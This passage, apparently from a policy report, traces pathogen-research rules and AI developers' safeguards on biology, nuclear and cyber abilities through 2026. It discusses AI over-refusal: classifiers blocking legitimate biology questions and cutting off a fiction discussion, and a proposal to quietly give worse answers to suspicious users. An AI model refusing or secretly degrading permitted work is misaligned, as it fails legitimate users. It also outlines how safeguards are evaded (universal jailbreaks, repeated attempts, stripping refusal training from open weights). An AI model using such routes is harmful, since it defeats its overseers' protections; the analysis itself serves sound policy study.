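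| Make an agent spread more easily | Make an agent more stable or spread more easily |
| Change which species it infects | Change which species or tissues it infects |
| Make an agent usable as a weapon | No direct equivalent |
| No direct equivalent | Make a population more susceptible |
| No direct equivalent | Create or recreate an extinct agent |

The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, as the committee had recommended. In 2005 the board supported publishing research that had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The board had no power to stop a paper, and it did not ask a journal to leave anything out until 2011.

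### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By 2011 it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections, although doctors probably missed milder cases. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread among mammals. Each produced a version that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

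On 20 December 2011 the advisory board asked the journals to publish the conclusions but remove the details that would let others repeat the work. It hoped the government could give the full papers to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured eventually publishing the papers in full.

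The board reversed itself on 30 March. It supported Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions clarified that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died from it. Supporters of publication also argued that laboratories monitoring wild viruses could look for the same genetic changes. Officials had found no practical and legal way to share the details only with selected scientists.

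The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to the American journal, because EU rules listed the virus and the technology for working with it. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the exemption for basic research did not apply, because the work had a practical aim. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence, so it remained unsettled whether a European government could use export rules to control a scientific paper.

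The researchers' pause, meant to last 60 days, lasted about a year. In February 2013, shortly after it ended, the US government released two documents on research with H5N1 and other dangerous agents, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The documents built on a March 2012 policy that required extra review when a federally funded project used one of 15 listed agents and might produce one of seven listed results. Mousepox was not one of the 15 agents, so the experiment that had prompted the Fink report would still not have required this review.

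### From funding pause to review, 2014 to 2024

Experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible became known as gain-of-function research. The term is loose because biologists also give microbes new functions for harmless reasons.

In the summer of 2014, staff at a government laboratory in Atlanta may have been exposed to live anthrax, and NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October the White House paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause halted 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS, some because researchers needed altered viruses to test treatments in mice.

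The health department ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework under which a panel of officials would review any proposal expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, one likely to spread widely in people and cause severe disease. The definition excluded work on vaccines and on monitoring natural viruses. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Such research may have been rare, or funding officials may have seldom recognised it.

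COVID-19 exposed a weakness in the definition, because a virus that kills only a small fraction of the people it infects can still cause a catastrophe. The advisory board had begun revising the rules in January 2020 but set the work aside to deal with the pandemic. Its 2023 proposals would have covered a broader set of viruses (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). Suspicion that US-funded work in Wuhan had contributed to the pandemic added to the pressure to revise the rules, although the origin of the virus remains unresolved.

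The White House issued a new policy on risky pathogen research in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would subject more studies to special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn little about the projects under review.

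### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In a notice that June, NIH said it would end its support for such research in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight.

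Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted more than 40 suspended NIH awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, the NIH flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But researchers often study how its bacteria resist drugs, and this work can match an entry on a list of dangerous results.

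The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It superseded the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and has no list of pathogens. A project loses federal funding if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the results in the right-hand column of the table above, and could seriously harm public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. If it is unclear whether a project meets both conditions, it goes through a review.

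1. The lead researcher compares the project with the definitions and states the conclusion in writing.
2. If the project might qualify, the researcher and a panel at the institution analyse its risks and benefits before applying for money.
3. If an agency is considering funding it, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it does not produce a banned result.
4. A single federal review body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
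5. If the funded work later appears to meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no concern. Researchers or institutions that fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Abandoning a harmless project carries no penalty, so a cautious university has a reason to drop any project that might be judged dangerous.

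Replacing the list closed the gap that the mousepox experiment had revealed, but it left researchers with less certainty, since they must now predict harm to society before they know their results. Lipsitch said the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

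Funding rules also don't cover some research. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had used commercially ordered DNA to reconstruct horsepox, a relative of smallpox that many believed extinct. An American company paid for the work, so no condition on federal grants applied. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar reviews. It also allows purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. A bill from Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters would turn part of the system into law by creating an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* supports creating the board.

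According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects stay suspended until agencies have issued guidance and the federal review body exists. The body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the projects as paused.

Other controls tightened at the same time. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said this contradicted the network's purpose. Unlike earlier rules, which restricted making new pathogens, this one restricts finding existing ones. By July 2027 federally funded scientists must also buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that comply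 with a national screening policy, which again places some of the control on a physical product.

Biological data may be restricted next. More than 100 researchers at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping to develop biological weapons, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026). The paper proposes leaving most biological data open and restricting the rest in four tiers, alongside the safeguards that AI developers build into their models.

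### Mirror life

Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins and DNA each use only one form. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, which would be built entirely from reversed molecules, does not exist.

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called for nobody to create a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of the scientists had worked towards creating one. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals, plants and soil with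 little to stop it. The group thought building one was at least a decade away and would require large advances.

Critics answer that the danger is speculative and that a ban could frighten funders away from useful mirror molecules. The *Science* group supported continued work on the molecules and wanted to stop only research aimed at creating a living mirror organism. The danger is harder to test than it was in the 1970s, when Rowe and Martin could feed altered bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory. Researchers can test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, but a full test would require making the organism, which they want to avoid.

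An early restriction also disrupts less, because no company sells mirror bacteria, few careers depend on them, and nobody has published a method that a rule would have to suppress. The 2026 US policy included the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban, but by September no government had outlawed the work by statute.

### Evidence on costs and benefits

The best measurement of costs comes from a 2010 study of the select agent rules by Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, which compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. The number of papers, the number of scientists and collaboration between institutions had all grown, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in federal research money. The security and paperwork required by the rules probably account for some of this increase. Congress had also greatly increased biodefence spending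 after the anthrax letters, and a field that suddenly receives more money may produce less per dollar anyway.

The evidence about later rules is mainly counts of stopped projects and the judgement of people the rules affected. The American Society for Microbiology wrote in July 2025 that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostics, and that the research was already under close scrutiny. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the society argued that the government should pay for safer facilities and training before resorting to bans. These objections are informed, but the society represents scientists who lose grants, and nobody has shown which treatments the pauses delayed.

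The benefits are even harder to measure, because accidents that a rule prevents are never recorded. SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, infecting nine people and killing one. But no confirmed outbreak has come from a deliberately enhanced pathogen, so estimates of that risk depend on assumptions. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used general accident rates to estimate that a laboratory working on highly transmissible flu had between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier accounted for the extra precautions in his own laboratory, such as vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets, and calculated that an accident there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

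## Safeguards on biology and weapons in AI models, 2023 to 2026

Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed about accidents among trained virologists in secure laboratories. In 2023 AI companies began to plan for a different danger, that a chatbot might give someone with little training enough help to make a biological weapon. Biology was the first subject for which they built special safeguards.

### The first frameworks

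Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI safety levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes (Anthropic, 2023). A model would reach the third level, ASL-3, if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as forms of deliberate misuse. Anthropic chose to test for biological weapons first.

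OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and covered cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The company would rate each model from low to critical in each field and release it only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. A model would rate high in CBRN if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or meaningfully help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course.

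Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) later explained why the company had started with biology. It argues that a virus can spread far beyond the people first attacked, while most weapons have local effects. Materials for biological weapons have also become easier to get, because made-to-order DNA is cheaper and laboratory kits are standardised, whereas a nuclear weapon still requires plutonium or enriched uranium. Chemical weapons need less exotic materials, but OpenAI judged their potential harm to be smaller, so it concentrated its testing on biology and used the results for both biological and chemical risks. Biologists had also spent decades listing dangerous agents and experiments, which probably made the field easier to start with.

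The case for these safeguards rests more on the severity of an attack than on its likelihood. Anthropic describes an AI-assisted biological attack as a low-probability event and acknowledges that its staff disagree about the size of the risk.

### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI's 2023 scale for persuasion compared a model's output with human writing and conversation. A model was rated medium if it could match a typical newspaper opinion piece, and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024, persuasion was the only risk category in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above low.

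In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* and introduced five tests for deciding whether to track a field. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and a scenario in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

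A manipulated election might do great damage without meeting that definition. OpenAI argued that the problem needed solutions across society, and it kept its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of influence campaigns. It did not claim that its models had become less persuasive, but it would no longer have to hold back a model solely because of its persuasive ability.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower category for further research because it could not properly study nuclear weapons without classified information. That left biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as its tracked fields. As of August 2025, Anthropic had formal capability thresholds for only two fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and autonomous AI research. It studied cybersecurity without setting a formal threshold (Anthropic,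 2025).

### From missing abilities to working safeguards

Until May 2025, the leading companies argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. Within about three months, four of them had switched to arguing that their most powerful models were safe because safeguards stopped people from using such abilities.

Anthropic was the first company to activate such safeguards, with Claude Opus 4. Its ASL-3 threshold for weapons was by then the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not established that the model met this threshold. It activated the safeguards because it was no longer confident that the model fell below the threshold, and because it wanted to practise using them before they were needed.

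To build the classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permitted, and permissible but relevant to weapons. It generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At first they covered only biological weapons. Making a weapon takes many answers over a long period, so Anthropic aimed the classifiers at universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across a whole subject. It was less concerned about single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Slower and more accurate classifiers checked conversations afterwards, and the company paid outside testers who found universal jailbreaks.

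Someone who stole a copy of the model could avoid all of these safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because a model's parameters take up so much space, these limits slow a theft and give staff time to notice it.

In June, OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach its own threshold. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, wanted safeguards that worked with "near perfection". In July, the company treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as "High" in biology and chemistry. Like Anthropic, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that a series of small improvements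 could take a model past the threshold even if no single release seemed decisive. OpenAI gave the same explanation for its next model in August (*GPT-5*).

Google DeepMind made a similar change that month with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and xAI did so with Grok 4. Both published less about their safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticized DeepMind for not specifying whether its classifiers blocked dangerous answers. xAI said it had installed filters, but Grok 4 still answered direct questions about making sarin. The post acknowledged that xAI might have chosen narrow filters on purpose.

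### What the tests measured

OpenAI's technical report *ChatGPT Agent* compares the agent with trained scientists and earlier models. OpenAI ran most of the tests on a version without the usual refusals, because refusals would hide what the model could answer.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, 350 questions | Above the human average, but no better than earlier models | Human average of 40% |
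| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Best of OpenAI's models, but below the experts | Median of 42% among 19 scientists with PhDs |
| Laboratory know-how that is rarely written down | Between the two human scores | 63% for a strong PhD scientist, 80% for experts' consensus answers |
| Hard biology questions that need a deep literature search | 4 of 10 correct | Average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model |

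Seven biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with the system. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. It also made mistakes that could set a less experienced person back by months. Another group of specialists found that it did not significantly help with designing new biological threats.

Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. A similar experiment in 2023, with weaker models, had found no statistically significant difference.

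A good plan may still fail in the laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small trial of basic laboratory work with eight people and found no benefit from Claude, although the groups with and without it both did surprisingly well. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks modelling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

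Critics disputed the companies' conclusions from both sides. A post on the blog AI Lab Watch argued that the companies had declared earlier models safe without showing it. Another post, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, pointed out that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, yet OpenAI had never explained why this did not mean the model could meaningfully help a novice. It added that it was unclear which test result would have worried OpenAI.

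The laboratory trials support the opposite complaint, that written tests exaggerate the danger. However, they used models from 2024 and mid-2025, and the larger trial could have missed a moderate benefit because so few novices finished it. The results justified uncertainty about these models, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI claimed in mid-2025. They gave less support to the firmer assurances about the models released just before. A precautionary rule also leaves decisions about safeguards largely to the developer's judgement, since no particular score requires them or allows the company to remove them.

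OpenAI's safeguards missed some dangerous requests in its own tests. Its refusal training prevented bad answers to 88% of the requests in one test set and 97% in another, and a separate monitor caught 84% in a third. If the two layers failed independently at the worse of these rates, about 2% of dangerous requests would get through, and a user who tried 50 times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds could be higher, because a clever prompt may defeat both layers at once, or lower, because repeated attempts may get an account closed. AI Lab Watch doubted that closing accounts would help much, since a user can open another.

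### Nuclear weapons and explosives

Restrictions also spread to nuclear weapons. A company without security clearances has trouble blocking nuclear secrets because it does not know exactly what they are. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency supplied a list of signs that distinguish work on a weapon from discussion of nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones.

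Once Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some ordinary discussions of events in the Middle East, which a second check of the wider conversation then cleared. The arrangement still gave a private company some of the benefit of classified knowledge without sharing the secrets. OpenAI had moved nuclear weapons out of its tracked fields four months earlier, partly because it lacked that knowledge.

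The same month, Anthropic rewrote its usage policy to name high-yield explosives alongside CBRN weapons. The old policy already banned help with weapons and explosives in general, so the change made an existing rule more specific and did not extend restrictions to a new field.

### False alarms

In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that a version of their classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A year later they described a new design that wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and increased computation by about 1%.

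Those averages include requests for recipes and spreadsheet help, which rarely mention viruses. Suppose one request in a hundred concerns biology and all the mistakenly blocked requests are among those. A rate of 0.38% would then mean that 38% of biology requests were blocked by mistake, and a rate of 0.05% would mean 5%. The true figures are probably lower, because some requests on other subjects are also blocked by mistake, but a virologist could easily be refused far more often than the published average suggests.

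Some of the filters' mistakes have little to do with laboratories. A reader of AI Lab Watch was asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets when the system cut off the answer mid-sentence. The answer had just included the words "biological monitoring" and "enhanced", and the reader guessed that genetically engineered characters in the story had set off the filter. A user who sees only a closed conversation cannot check such a guess or know how to rephrase the question.

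Some of the refusals biologists get from AI models are deliberate. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explained that the company trains its public models to give high-level answers about topics like virology and genetic engineering, but to withhold step-by-step instructions and detailed help with failed experiments. Such troubleshooting help is one of the things working biologists most want from an assistant, but a novice whose weapon had failed would need it too, so a more accurate classifier would not remove the conflict.

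The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association, warns that filters may often block legitimate scientific questions. It also lists some experimental methods, such as training a model on false but plausible instructions or quietly giving worse answers to users who seem suspicious. These could harm researchers more than a refusal would, because a scientist may waste months on a subtly wrong protocol instead of looking elsewhere.

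Anthropic has mainly responded by reducing the errors and providing ways around them. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that false alarms had halved since May. If the classifiers stopped a conversation, the user could continue it with an older, less capable model, and biological research companies could apply for an exemption. Anthropic checks that applicants are legitimate organisations with basic security and a record of following its rules, and it can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

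### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI took verified access further by restricting an entire model to vetted users. It released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April 2026. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

Applicants must show that they do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure system. At first only business customers in the United States could apply. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

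Wybitul proposed checking individuals, but OpenAI checks organisations. This is probably safer, because an employer can supervise its staff and has more to lose from misuse, though an insider like Bruce Ivins would still pass the check. It also favours large companies that already have compliance departments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a student or independent researcher cannot get access just by buying a subscription.

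People outside the programme may not lose much. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that a later version of the specialised model scored 63.2% on a test of predicting and improving laboratory experiments, while GPT-5.5, the general model, scored 55.8%. OpenAI treats both as "High" in biology. Anyone can also use a free add-on to connect OpenAI's general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. For a biologist, the models may differ more in which questions they will answer.

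### Restricting the training data

Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for information about pathogens.

| Level | Examples of data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data, with no restrictions |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
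| 2 | Data on how animal viruses with pandemic potential jump between species, survive outside the body or escape detection |
| 3 | Data on how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and drugs |
| 4 | Data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones |

For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their programs to a secure computer system and receive only checked results, without downloading the data. Officials would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak. The scheme focuses on newly created data because nobody can withdraw what is already public.

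The developers of two biology models, ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2, which works with genomes, left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did poorly on tasks involving those viruses. But when researchers gave Evo 2 additional training on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out of a published model's training therefore offers limited protection if anyone can download that data and train the model on it.

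Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their levels, which are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does before it can predict dangerous changes. Some models already predict how well a virus will survive and spread using only its genetic sequence. If that approach keeps improving, the rules would have to cover a much larger amount of ordinary data. General chatbots are a further problem because they learn biology from textbooks and papers that also teach people how to make vaccines.

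### Open-weight models and the position in late 2026

By 2026 the companies were adding to their biology safeguards while changing the frameworks around them. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the safety levels in an appendix and has separate sections for risk reports and for recommendations to the whole industry. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in June, sets out a plan for using AI to strengthen defences against disease. Some executives and biosecurity experts now expect biology to be the next field to need securing after cybersecurity, according to OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, even though the companies had begun with biology. Biological abilities are harder to test than hacking abilities, which can be tested entirely on computers.

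Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier and can undo its refusal training with a modest amount of further training. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is harder to undo. In August 2025 the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute showed that small models trained on filtered data resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology. Those models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt.

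OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models that same month. It had filtered out some hazardous material during training. It then trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, and found that even this version did not reach its "High" threshold.

That result is weak evidence about the much stronger open models that other developers have since published, such as Kimi K3. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so by late 2026 the strongest open models have probably passed the general level at which Anthropic and OpenAI decided in mid-2025 that they could no longer rule out serious help for a novice. The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that open models could make safeguards on closed models obsolete in this way, and recommended stronger defences outside the models.

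In 2023 Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models did not justify lowering its own standards, because doing so would encourage a race to the bottom. By 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had reserved the right in their frameworks to relax some safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

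## Restrictions on AI hacking capabilities, 2025 to 2026

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a program with a security flaw, or vulnerability, and checking whether it can write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. As scores on these tests rose, companies went from forbidding misuse to blocking requests, and then to limiting their best hacking models to approved users.

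### From usage rules to a "High" rating

In August 2025 Anthropic added a section to its usage policy on compromising computers and networks. The section banned malicious hacking but let customers look for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. The consent requirement was difficult to enforce because the model could not check whether the owner had consented.

Skilled attackers were already using such models. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model and software built around it to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

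In December OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, its third coding model in a row to improve sharply on one of the company's main hacking tests. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a "High" model as one that can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills, so it set a threshold on a separate test for each skill.

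OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on three skills. Professional-level hacking puzzles tested how well it could find and exploit flaws, and it matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A simulated network tested whether it could carry out an attack from start to finish. The third skill was consistency, on which GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short. OpenAI measured this with 34 challenges involving real flaws in web applications, and ran each one three times. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of attempts and GPT-5.2-Codex in 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102. This gain helped move GPT-5.3-Codex into a category with much heavier safeguards.

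OpenAI acknowledged that passing all three tests did not prove the model was "High". The simulated network, for example, had no defenders who might notice the attack. As in biology, the company acted because it could not rule the ability out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious on X, calling the model the first that "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

The safeguards included Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme under which OpenAI's models refuse fewer requests from verified security workers. Members still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams that repair open-source software and critical infrastructure.

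### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

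*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In a separate test on open-source software, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully updated programs, and Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

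The model also found flaws that people had missed for decades. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let a remote attacker crash the machine. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits overnight and had a working one by morning.

Outsiders could not check most of these findings, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the rest secret. Anthropic published hashes of some reports so that it could later prove it already had them. Contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model.

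This backlog was also the best argument for restricting the model. If Anthropic had released it in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while more than 99% of them were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they had from fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026), writing from outside the company, agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. RUSI notes that others saw the restriction as a publicity stunt.

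Anthropic worried more about exploits than about the flaws themselves. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Mythos Preview could combine several partial successes into a complete attack, and that this was one of the main reasons for its limited release. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not specific training, so Anthropic probably could not have removed it without making the model a worse programmer. Anthropic later kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training but still screened that model's traffic for hacking, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

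OpenAI responded a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses less security work. OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models do to verifying who uses them. In May the company added GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview (OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026)). OpenAI may offer wider access partly because its models are weaker. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.5 earned 34% of the available points, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview.

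### The public release of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models compares Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.8, which was already public.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
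|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a crash or worse in open-source programs | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Points for exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

The models differed much less at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks. A company that wanted to help defenders but withhold the most dangerous ability could therefore let users find flaws and block them from developing attacks, although the two tasks overlap.

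In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. But no model completed an attack on a similar network with basic defences added, and Mythos 5 failed on a simulated industrial control system that Mythos Preview had attacked successfully in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly protected networks once it was inside them.

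Fable 5's hacking safeguards work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. If they flag the request, the app sends it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. In Anthropic's test on the Chrome engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, though only after an average of 27 turns. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company also rerouted certain requests about biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Fortune (2026) reported early data showing that at least 95% of sessions had no rerouting.

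### The hidden limit on AI research

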